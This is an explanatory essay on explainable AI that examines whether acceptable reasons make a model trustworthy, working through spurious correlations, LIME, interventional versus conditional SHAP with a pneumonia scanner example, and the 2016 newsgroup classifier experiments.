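# Explainable AI as a basis for trust: do acceptable reasons make a model's predictions more trustworthy?

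## What is the argument that good reasons make a model trustworthy?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that develops ways to explain to people why a model produced a particular output. An explanation can be a list of weighted factors, an image with some regions highlighted, or a few sentences of written reasons. People want these methods because many accurate models are black boxes. Even someone who can see every number inside a large neural network cannot tell from them how it got from a chest X-ray to the word "pneumonia".

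People often use explanations to decide whether to rely on a model. For example, an explanation shows a doctor that a program predicted flu mainly from a patient's sneezing and headache. She would have relied on the same symptoms, so she concludes that the program is sound. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on how models learn.

### How a model learns and what its test score measures

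Most of these models learn from labelled data. A developer collects examples with known answers, such as X-rays that radiologists have marked as showing pneumonia or not, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to minimize its errors on them. Bell and Wang (2024) describe the limits of this procedure in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. The developer wants a function *f* that maps every input to the right output, but nobody can write *f* down, so the algorithm returns an approximation, *f\**, that fits the training examples. Infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and the developer has only limited control over which of them the algorithm finds.

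Their example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, most cows are in pasture and most camels are in desert, so a rule based on background colour fits about as well as a rule based on the animals. A model that has learned the background rule will label a cow on sand as a camel.

Developers usually check a trained model by measuring its held-out accuracy, which is how often it is right on a random part of the data set aside before training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not the camel problem, because the held-out photographs come from the same source and have the same backgrounds.

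In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difficulty with a toy example. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons always in the other two. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three do well on held-out pictures from the same source, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule the network learned. It had learned location. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing.

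Moving the shapes is a small example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. In medicine, simply changing hospitals can cause such a shift. Bell and Wang, as well as Geirhos and colleagues, describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, whose pneumonia model did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, and the token showed which hospital the X-ray came from. Since some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, the model could predict pneumonia reasonably well without much information about lungs.

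*Putting the I in AML* (De Marchi, Ciotti and colleagues, 2026), a review of machine learning in acute myeloid leukaemia, describes a survival model trained on patients in Toulouse and tested on patients in Bordeaux. For patients taking azacitidine, one version of the model reached an AUC of only 0.55. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so random guessing scores 0.5. The review attributes such drops in performance at a new site to biases in demographics, treatment and laboratory practice that development and test data share when they come from the same place.

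### What makes a feature spurious

A feature is any property of the input that a model can use, such as a word, a laboratory value, or a patch of an image. Statisticians call the link between a feature and an outcome spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arises by chance or because a third variable causes both. Bell and Wang reviewed the machine-learning literature on spurious links and found very few papers that rely on this definition.

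The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from night-time light might do fairly well. On Bell and Wang's reading, machine-learning researchers object to a correlation when it is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise to new data, is one that a human doing the task would not use, or does social or ethical harm.

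The metal token is bad on all of these grounds at once, which makes it a convincing example but a slightly misleading one, because a reason can be bad on one ground and good on another. A rule that predicts the tide from the brightness of the sky might still hold next year, even though no sailor would use it. The doctor can judge whether the flu program's factors are relevant and whether a person would use them, but she wants to know whether the program will work on her next patient. She is inferring one of Bell and Wang's grounds from another, and that inference needs support.

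*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) defines a spurious correlation as an association ⟨*y*, *a*⟩ between a label *y* and an attribute *a* that is not itself predictive of *y*. Even this formal definition depends on judgement, because it assumes the set of such attributes is already known, and in practice somebody has to decide which attributes belong in it. A spurious feature is one that is correlated with the outcome in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. An acceptable factor is one that experts in the field regard as a proper reason for the prediction.

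### Trust, and what an explanation can do to it

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model, and trustworthiness is whether the model deserves that trust. Either can exist without the other. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) ties both to a "contract", an explicit statement of what the model is supposed to do. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can do what the contract states.

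They also distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if changing the model's trustworthiness would change the trust. Suppose a user relies on a program because its interface looks professional. Good interfaces often come with good models, because well-funded teams tend to produce both. But if someone made the predictions worse without changing the interface, this user would keep relying on them. The user's trust is therefore unwarranted even when the model happens to be good.

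An explanation might affect people in the same way as a handsome interface. Checking whether it does requires distinguishing two properties that much of the literature conflates, according to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction. In their example, one model makes predictions and a separate text generator, trained on justifications written by people, writes the justifications. The texts may well sound right, but nothing guarantees that they describe what the first model did. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending and believes the explanation that comes with it.

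Asking people to judge an explanation measures only how plausible it is. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could check the explanation against the model's real workings would not need it. They also warn that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. For example, a text classifier's explanations could highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to rely on the better-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights had no bearing on how the classifier worked.

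### The argument as stated in 2016

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) is an influential statement of the argument from good reasons. It distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. The paper argues that "humans usually have prior knowledge about the application domain", which they can use to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. In its flu example, the doctor sees sneezing and headache listed as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, then decides whether to accept the diagnosis. For trust in the whole model, the paper proposes showing the user several explained predictions, chosen to be representative.

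Much of the paper's case rests on the weakness of held-out accuracy as evidence. It cites a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis in both the training and held-out data. A model that uses the ID will score well on the test but fail in the clinic. This problem would be hard to spot from the raw records and predictions, but a list of the model's reasons that included "patient ID" would reveal it. Explanations also expose bad reasons in the paper's best-known demonstrations, which involve a pair of newsgroup text classifiers and a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies.

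To produce such lists they introduced a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It takes the case in question, makes many variants of it by deleting words or greying out patches of the image, runs the model on each variant, and fits a simple formula to the results, with more weight on variants close to the original. In symbols, the explanation of a case *x* is the simple model *g* that minimises

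L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*),

where *f* is the black box, π measures closeness to *x*, L measures how badly *g* matches *f* in that neighbourhood, and Ω penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of words. What the doctor reads are the weights of *g*. She is looking at a stand-in for the model, and the stand-in only has to match the model near this one patient.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues later restated the argument and made its conditions explicit. In their account, intrinsic trust arises only when the user understands the model's true reasoning process and that process matches the user's prior idea of good reasoning. They compare this to a doctor who gains credibility by citing respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, as when a doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses, and it requires test cases that resemble the ones the model will face.

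### The argument in recent medical writing

This argument is still common. In their review, De Marchi and colleagues argue that accuracy alone does not justify using a model in patient care, and that explanations are "a condition of clinical use". They write that persuasive explanations point to something a haematologist already recognises. They hold up as an example SCEMILA, a system that classifies leukaemia from images of blood cells and marks the cells it weighted most heavily. In 89% of cases, the marked cells agreed with features that experts had labelled, and De Marchi and colleagues commend this as explanation "that travels to the bedside".

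That 89% measures plausibility, or how often the highlighted cells are ones an expert would pick. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using labels from people to evaluate faithfulness, because such labels reflect what the model ought to do. SCEMILA's highlights come from attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much each part of the input counts at one stage of the computation. Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights describe a model's reasons, and several studies provide evidence against it. The agreement may still be good news about SCEMILA, but concluding that the model deserves trust requires further premises.

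Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, make a similar argument for biomedicine in general. They would not deploy even the most accurate black box without a way to explain it, because they think nobody could otherwise be certain whether it had learned meaningful features or incorrect ones. But they distinguish more carefully than most between faithfulness and plausibility. They consider faithfulness essential and plausibility merely desirable, and they warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive the user about how the model behaves.

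### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument from acceptable reasons to a trustworthy model needs four things to be true:

1. The explanation is faithful.
2. The expert can tell acceptable factors from spurious ones.
3. Models that use acceptable factors perform better in use than models that use spurious ones.
4. The explanations that the expert inspects represent the cases the model will meet.

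All four are present in the 2016 paper, some as things the researchers tested and some as things they built into the set-up.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested LIME's faithfulness on models small enough to read, which used at most ten features for any one case, so the true reasons for each prediction were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on two collections of product reviews. This is a good result, but these models could be understood without LIME. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to diverge from the model on some inputs, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would rather researchers ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input than whether it is faithful outright.

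In their simulated experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and assumed that the expert would recognise them. That is reasonable for a factor like a patient ID. De Marchi and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a leukaemia model relies heavily on CD33, a protein on the surface of blood cells that laboratories detect by staining. The model might be using real biology or an artefact of the stain, and the explanation lists "CD33" either way. They say that only a haematologist who knows the disease can tell which, but it is not clear how even a haematologist could tell from the explanation alone.

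The researchers designed their experiment so that models relying on acceptable factors would perform better. They added ten artificial features to the review data. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other. In the final test data, it appeared in 10% of both, so it no longer helped to predict the class. The researchers then found pairs of models whose validation accuracy was within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A simulated user chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on the artificial features, and this choice was a good indicator of which model did better on the test data. But the features the user distrusted were the ones that stopped being predictive, which is not guaranteed outside the experiment. Geirhos and colleagues make a related point about medicine, where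 people may want a model that improves on the human decision rule and so should not judge it by its resemblance to that rule.

People will read only a few explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues use an algorithm called submodular pick to choose representative cases. It looks for a small set whose explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible. This is sensible, but the algorithm can only choose from cases the developer already has. Explanations picked from patients in Toulouse may sum up the model's behaviour there very well and still leave out errors it makes in Bordeaux.

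### Rejecting a model and certifying one

Rejecting a model requires fewer premises than certifying one. An auditor can reject a model for relying on patient IDs if they have one faithful explanation and know that an ID number is a bad reason for a diagnosis. The case need not be typical. To certify a model, the auditor needs all four premises to hold across all future cases, including kinds of patient that nobody has looked at yet. Jacovi and Goldberg observe the same asymmetry in tests of explanation methods: a single counter-example can show that a method is unfaithful, but proving it faithful would require checking a very large number of inputs, or the entire input space.

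Suppose that a spurious feature decides one prediction in twenty, that the explanations are faithful, and that the expert always recognises the feature when it appears. The chance that ten randomly chosen explanations all look clean is then 0.95¹⁰, so the flawed model would pass the inspection about 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an expert who initially thought a sound model and this flawed one equally likely should be about 63% confident that the model is sound after seeing ten clean explanations. A single explanation that shows the spurious feature would establish that the model is the flawed one. It takes 59 clean explanations to bring the flawed model's chance of passing below 5%, even assuming faithful explanations, an expert who never misses the feature, and cases drawn at random from those the model will be used on.

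Ribeiro and colleagues use explanations both to expose models that rely on bad reasons and to increase trust in models, without remarking on the difference. In one example, Google's Inception image classifier labelled a photograph of an acoustic guitar as an electric guitar, and the explanation highlighted the fretboard. They write that an explanation like this "enhances trust in the classifier", even though its top answer was wrong, because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. That is a fair diagnosis of one mistake, but an understandable mistake still counts as an error when judging how often the classifier is right.

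In their review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) report that studies of risk models in cardiac surgery now routinely include SHAP, a family of methods that use a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among its features. They value SHAP because it helps clinicians detect implausible model behaviour and discuss individual cases, and they call explainability a prerequisite for trust. But they also say that knowing why a model produced a number does not establish that the number is correct. They do not accept explanations as a substitute for testing the model on patients from elsewhere or for checking its calibration, meaning that about ten in a hundred patients with a predicted 10% risk of death actually die.

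Rejecting a model because its reasons seem bad can also be a mistake. An unfaithful explanation may attribute a prediction to a feature that the model hardly uses, and an expert may dismiss a real but unfamiliar signal as an artefact.

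## How does SHAP turn a prediction into a list of factors?

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, can attribute part of a prediction to a feature that the model never uses. Whether it does depends on how the software fills in missing features, a setting that people who read the results rarely see. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the method in 2017. Nativel, Dandou and colleagues (2026) call it by far the most widely adopted attribution technique in the medical and oncology literature in *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*.

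### Dividing a payoff

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a profit among the people who earned it together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the problem with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Suppose the employees arrive one at a time, and each arrival changes the profit. An employee's Shapley value is the change her arrival makes, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. The average is needed because an employee's contribution depends on who is already there. For example, a second driver adds little if the company has only one van.

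In SHAP, the features are the employees and the prediction is the profit. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. The model has *d* features in total, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The value function v(S) stands for the prediction when only the features in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* joins S. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that a random order puts exactly the members of S ahead of *i*.

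With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½ ( v({1}) − v(∅) ) + ½ ( v({1,2}) − v({2}) ),

where ∅ is the empty group, with no features known.

### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount, v(all features) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every group get equal shares.
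- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any group gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's share in it is the sum of its shares in those two.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that classifies attribution methods by their mathematical assumptions. The proof starts with a simple game whose value is 1 if everyone in some group T is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives nothing to players outside T, and symmetry and efficiency then require the players in T to split the value equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the remaining shares.

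For a model *f* and a patient *x*, v(all features) is the prediction *f*(x), and v(∅) is the average prediction E[*f*(X)] over the baseline, the reference data against which SHAP measures the patient. Efficiency then becomes the property known as completeness:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = *f*(x) − E[*f*(X)].

If a model gives a patient a 70% risk of pneumonia and the average patient gets 20%, the patient's SHAP values add up to the difference of 50 percentage points. LIME doesn't guarantee that its values will add up to this difference. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) also points out that the two methods explain different things. For a driver's predicted chance of a crash, SHAP explains how the prediction differs from the average for all drivers, while LIME explains how it differs from predictions for similar drivers.

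Completeness requires only that the numbers add up to 50 points, so a set that gives the whole amount to the wrong feature still satisfies it. The dummy axiom doesn't guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets nothing, because all four axioms concern the value function *v*, not the model *f*. If knowing an ignored feature changes *v*, that feature gets a share without violating any axiom.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) criticize the linearity axiom in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They note that Shapley's rule is unique only because of this axiom, and that the sum of two games has no very clear meaning. They also consider a model that multiplies its inputs together, where the inputs are independent and average zero. Every input then gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. With inputs of 10 and 0.1,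 the prediction is 1 and each input gets 0.5. The equal split is defensible because neither input has any effect without the other, but it will mislead anyone who takes the shares as a measure of how unusual each input is.

The sign of a SHAP value is also easy to misread, because a positive value doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the score. In another example from Kumar and colleagues, a model scores people by *f*(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0 and someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the SHAP value of x is +2. Raising x would still lower that person's score, because 2 is the maximum.

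### Two ways to leave a feature out

Most models need a value for every input, so you can't run a pneumonia model on half of a patient's record to find v(S). The software has to fill in the missing inputs with values from the baseline data, and there are two common ways to choose them.

Interventional SHAP keeps the patient's own values for the features in S and draws the others from the data regardless of those values:

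v(S) = E[ *f*(x_S, X_rest) ].

Conditional SHAP draws the others given the known features, which in principle means drawing only from cases that match the patient on S:

v(S) = E[ *f*(X) | X_S = x_S ].

Some researchers call interventional SHAP "marginal" and conditional SHAP "observational". Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, illustrates the practical difference with a model whose features include a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. To explain a prediction for a twelve-year-old, interventional SHAP will sometimes run the model on a twelve-year-old with a licence, whereas conditional SHAP will not, because no such person appears in the data.

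If the features are independent of each other, both versions give the same answer. Aas and colleagues show that for a linear model, this answer is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. But clinical features are seldom independent, and when they are correlated, one version can give a feature a SHAP value of zero while the other does not.

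### The opacity and the portable scanner

A model that predicts pneumonia might use two features, each 0 or 1. One is opacity, a cloudy patch on the lung, which is an acceptable factor in the diagnosis. The other is whether the technician used a portable scanner. This feature is spurious. Staff take portable scanners to patients who are too ill to move, so using one is correlated with pneumonia but isn't a sign of it. Both features are 1 in 40% of patients and 0 in another 40%. Another 10% have an opacity and a fixed scanner, and the last 10% have no opacity and a portable scanner.

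The model outputs 1 exactly when the scanner is portable. It ignores the lungs completely, so a reviewer ought to reject it.

Take a patient with both features at 1. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide. The value function looks like this:

| Features known | Interventional v | Conditional v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
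| Scanner only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Interventional and conditional SHAP differ only in the row where the opacity alone is known. Interventional SHAP samples the scanner type from all patients, half of whom had a portable scanner. Conditional SHAP samples it from patients with an opacity, 80% of whom had a portable scanner.

Interventional SHAP therefore gives

- opacity: ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0
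- scanner: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

and conditional SHAP gives

- opacity: ½ (0.8 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.15
- scanner: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.8) = 0.35.

Both pairs add up to 0.5, as completeness requires. But conditional SHAP gives the opacity 30% of the credit, even though changing the opacity never changes the model's output. This is because, in the data, patients with an opacity are more likely to have been scanned with a portable scanner, so knowing about the opacity raises the expected prediction.

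Rozenfeld derives a formula for this effect in linear models with two features measured in standard units. If the model does not use feature 1, that feature's conditional SHAP value is still ½ρβ₂x₁, where ρ is the correlation between the features, β₂ is the coefficient of feature 2, and x₁ is the patient's value for feature 1. In the scanner example, ρ is 0.6, β₂ is 0.5 and x₁ is 1, which gives 0.15 again.

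Now suppose that the two features always coincide, so that every patient with an opacity was scanned with a portable scanner and nobody else was. Knowing the opacity now determines the prediction, so its conditional value function rises from 0.8 to 1, and each feature gets 0.25. A model that uses only the opacity also gets 0.25 for each feature, so a reviewer could not use conditional SHAP values to tell the sound model from the bad one. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same case as its opening example against conditional SHAP.

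Interventional SHAP does separate the two models, giving the scanner 0.5 in one and 0 in the other. To do so, it has to run them on inputs that combine an opacity with a fixed scanner, a combination that no patient in this version of the data has. The two models make the same prediction for every patient in the data.

With more features, the credit spreads further. If nine acceptable factors all coincided with the scanner, conditional SHAP would give each of the ten features 0.05, so nine tenths of the credit would go to factors the model does not use. The way a hospital lays out its database can also change the result. Kumar and colleagues show this for a duplicated feature, and their formulas apply to the original 40/40/10/10 example. Suppose a second column in the records always repeats the scanner type. The opacity's conditional value falls from 0.15 to 0.10, and each scanner column gets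 0.20. The scanner's total rises from 0.35 to 0.40, although the predictions are the same.

This also happens with real data. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicts mortality from a US health survey without using body mass index. Conditional SHAP still assigns body mass index high importance, because it is correlated with features the model does use, such as arm circumference and systolic blood pressure.

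### What the common tools compute

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they proposed approximating them with interventional ones, assuming for simplicity that the features are independent. As a result, KernelSHAP, their general-purpose tool, is defined with conditional averages but computes interventional ones. Janzing and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both point out this mismatch.

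KernelSHAP needs only the ability to run the model. It picks a group of features S, keeps the patient's values for them, and fills in the rest from a row of the baseline data. It runs the model on this hybrid patient, repeats this with other rows, and averages the outputs to estimate v(S). After doing this for many groups, it fits a linear formula to the results, and the formula's coefficients are the SHAP values.

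The fit gives a group of size |S| the weight (d − 1) / ( C(d,|S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ), where C(d,|S|) is the number of groups of that size. In a model with ten features, a group of one gets a weight of 0.1 and a group of five gets about 0.0014. Very small and very large groups get the most weight because they show most clearly what a single feature adds. Using every possible group would give the exact Shapley values, but 20 features already make more than a million groups, so in practice the tool uses a sample.

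Other tools exploit the structure of a particular kind of model:

| Tool | Missing features | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | Interventional by default | Samples groups of features and fits a weighted regression; works with any model |
| TreeSHAP, interventional setting | Interventional | Exact calculation for models made of decision trees |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent setting | Conditional, estimated from how the training cases spread over the branches | Fast calculation, but the conditional averages are approximate |
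| DeepSHAP | Interventional | Passes contributions backwards through a neural network; approximate for most networks |

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP only approximates conditional values. Kumar and colleagues explain that it gives no credit to features the trees do not use, because the trees contain no information about how those features are distributed. A tree that copied the scanner model would split on the scanner alone, so path-dependent TreeSHAP should return 0 and 0.5 for the example patient, not 0.15 and 0.35. In simulations, Aas and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's estimates of the true conditional values can be highly inaccurate when features depend on each other.

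True conditional values are hard to get from a finite dataset. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Few other people in the data will have exactly that height, and perhaps none will also match on weight and blood pressure. The analyst can accept near matches, assume that the features follow a convenient distribution, or train another model to predict the missing values. Each option adds its own error, which is hard to measure because nobody knows the true conditional averages.

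The analyst also has to choose the baseline data. Chen and colleagues note that an older man's mortality risk can be compared with everyone's or with that of other older men, and these are different questions with different answers. In the scanner example, suppose a hospital takes its baseline from an intensive care unit where every X-ray comes from a portable machine. The average prediction and the patient's prediction are then both 1, so there is no difference for SHAP to divide among the features. The scanner gets a SHAP value of 0 even though it is the only feature the model uses.

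### How experts review a SHAP ranking

In a typical review, a developer computes SHAP values for a large set of patients and ranks the features by their average absolute value. The developer then shows a domain expert a bar chart of the top ten or twenty. The expert checks whether those features belong at the top, and often whether each one raises or lowers the prediction as she would expect, and the model passes the review if they look right to her.

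Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson (2018), who observed a corporate data science team. In one meeting, project managers judged a model useful solely from its list of important features, because several highly weighted ones matched their intuitions about the business. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded the managers that such models use complicated mathematics and can find things people do not know. It is hard to see what ranking could have counted against the model, since even unfamiliar features were treated as discoveries. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020), in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

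Even a stricter reviewer gets different results from the two versions. In the original scanner example, the average absolute values from conditional SHAP are 0.41 for the scanner and 0.15 for the opacity, so a reviewer who knows the scanner is spurious would catch the bad model. If the two features always coincide, both average 0.25 and she might miss it. She could also reject a sound model. For a model that uses only the opacity, conditional SHAP averages 0.41 for the opacity and 0.15 for the scanner, and a reviewer who rejects any model whose explanation gives weight to the scanner would reject this one.

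Nativel and colleagues see the same problem in cancer models built on gene activity, where many genes rise and fall together. SHAP values can be unstable in these models, and importance can shift arbitrarily from one correlated gene to another. They advise treating a highly ranked gene as a hypothesis to be confirmed in independent groups of patients or in the laboratory, which is sensible for anyone looking for biological mechanisms. For someone deciding whether to trust a model, this instability means that a familiar gene may rank near the top because it is correlated with other genes.

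### Which version is right?

Much of the dispute comes down to whether a feature that the model ignores should ever get credit.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional calculation, which measures the effect of the opacity entry by setting it and drawing the scanner entry from its ordinary distribution. They treat the model as a physical system whose inputs cause its output, and they distinguish a patient's real characteristics from the numbers someone enters into the program. Opacities and portable scanners go together in the real world, but changing the opacity entry from 0 to 1 in the program leaves the scanner entry as it was. The argument doesn't require knowing how the features cause each other in the world. If the argument is right, the shortcut in KernelSHAP was already correct, and trying to improve it by estimating conditional averages makes it worse.

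Aas and colleagues had proposed such an improvement earlier in 2019. They start from a different idea of v(S), that it should be the best guess at the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. The best guess is the conditional average if guesses are judged by squared error, the usual measure. On this view, KernelSHAP's independence assumption is false for most data and can lead to very wrong explanations even when the model is linear. They report that their method approximates the true Shapley values more accurately. But they define the true values as the conditional ones, so this result doesn't show which version people should want.

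Another objection to interventional SHAP is that it can run the model on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues imagine a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the other two. Interventional SHAP will run this model on cases where that relationship doesn't hold. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's output on them is more or less arbitrary, yet it affects the explanation. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built discriminatory models that behaved differently on the artificial cases, which made the explanations look fair.

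Some people defend giving credit to features the model ignores. A lender's model might leave out race but use postcode as a proxy for it, and an auditor would want to know. Conditional SHAP can reveal this link because race helps to predict the postcode and therefore the decision. But it cannot distinguish a model that relies on a proxy from one that uses a legitimate factor that happens to be correlated with something objectionable. The opacity-only model uses a legitimate factor, yet conditional SHAP still gives the scanner 0.15.

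Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". Conditional SHAP needs extra modelling of how the features relate, and its results depend on which features one includes. Interventional SHAP depends on how the model behaves on inputs where it has no data. They conclude that Shapley values are not a general solution to the problem of feature importance, and they recommend methods designed for specific uses.

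Rozenfeld, one of several researchers who have since tried to resolve the dispute, firmly favors the interventional approach. He shows that with two correlated features, the conditional SHAP values are the average of those from two causal assumptions, one that the first feature causes the second and one that the second causes the first, and neither has to be true. He regards impossible inputs as a practical problem that better data or better extrapolation could reduce, but inventing causes from correlations as a mistake in principle. His argument seems decisive against reading the opacity's 0.15 as an effect of the opacity. It has less force against an auditor who only wants to know which features carry information about the prediction.

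*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap. It sets features in the interventional way but discards any combination that falls outside the region where real data lie. In the original scanner example, every combination occurs, so if the region includes them all, ManifoldShap agrees with interventional SHAP and gives the opacity 0. If the two features always coincide, it discards the mixed cases and gives each feature 0.25, as conditional SHAP does. This keeps the model's arbitrary behaviour on impossible patients from affecting the explanation, but it also discards the only cases on which the scanner model and the opacity model differ.

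Chen and colleagues recommend interventional SHAP for learning which inputs the model's formula uses, and conditional SHAP for learning which features carry information about its output. Sarpong and Commey, in their 2026 taxonomy, take a similar view of attribution methods in general. They consider the question of which explanation is correct usually ill-posed, because every method makes assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent and what the prediction should be compared with. They also cite an impossibility theorem to argue that some disagreement is unavoidable.

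Their simplest illustration is a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets an attribution of ½. Against a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct for their baselines. For SHAP, they consider the interventional version natural for debugging a model and the conditional version natural for measuring predictive importance in the data as observed. In a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, they ask researchers to state which version they computed.

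This disclosure would help the reviewer in the scanner example, who is asking about the model's formula. If she knows that the opacity's value of 0.15 is interventional and exact, she can conclude that the model's output changes with the opacity for at least some combination of inputs, though possibly one that no patient has. If the value is conditional, the model may not use any information from the lungs.

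## Do models that use acceptable factors hold up better on new data?

The third premise of the argument from good reasons is that models that use acceptable factors perform better in use than models that use spurious ones. Unless this is true, the reviewer can't count acceptable factors in a model's favour, even if she has a complete and correct list of the features it uses and all of them are acceptable.

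A model can do better on new data by scoring higher there or by losing less of its held-out accuracy, and it can do one without the other. For example, a model that gives every patient the same answer may lose almost no accuracy at a new hospital because its accuracy was already low. A small drop is therefore useful only if the model also scores reasonably well.

### The newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the premise in 2016 on a classifier that distinguished messages in an atheism newsgroup from those in a Christian one. It classified 94.0% of held-out messages correctly. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Even without the message headers, the classifier used the names of frequent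 posters.

The researchers removed many of these words from the dataset by hand and trained a second classifier on the cleaned version. To test both classifiers outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about each topic.

| Classifier | Held-out messages | New web pages | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% | 36.7 points |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% | 19.6 points |

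The cleaned classifier scored higher on the web pages and lost less accuracy, but anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the original. Random guessing would score 50% because each topic had the same number of pages, so the original classifier had learned very little that was useful outside the newsgroups.

The researchers then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which classifier would do better in the real world. The participants knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. They saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six messages, with at most six words per explanation. The experiment compared two explanation methods and two ways of choosing the messages, with 100 people for each combination. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four combinations, and they did best when LIME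 produced the explanations and the submodular pick algorithm chose the messages.

Lay people could also do the cleaning. Ten of them looked at explanations of the original classifier and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained it separately with each person's deletions, producing ten classifiers. Five new people then cleaned each of these, and a third round produced 250 classifiers from the resulting 50. Accuracy on the web pages improved on average, although none of the participants had seen the pages or knew they existed. With submodular pick, participants removed about 200 words from each line of classifiers, and at least half of the participants had chosen 174 of them. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier.

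This is good evidence that the premise can hold and that ordinary people can sometimes act on it. But it supports preferring one classifier over the other more than it supports trusting either. Someone who correctly prefers the cleaned classifier but expects it to be right 88.6% of the time will overestimate its accuracy on new data by almost 20 percentage points.

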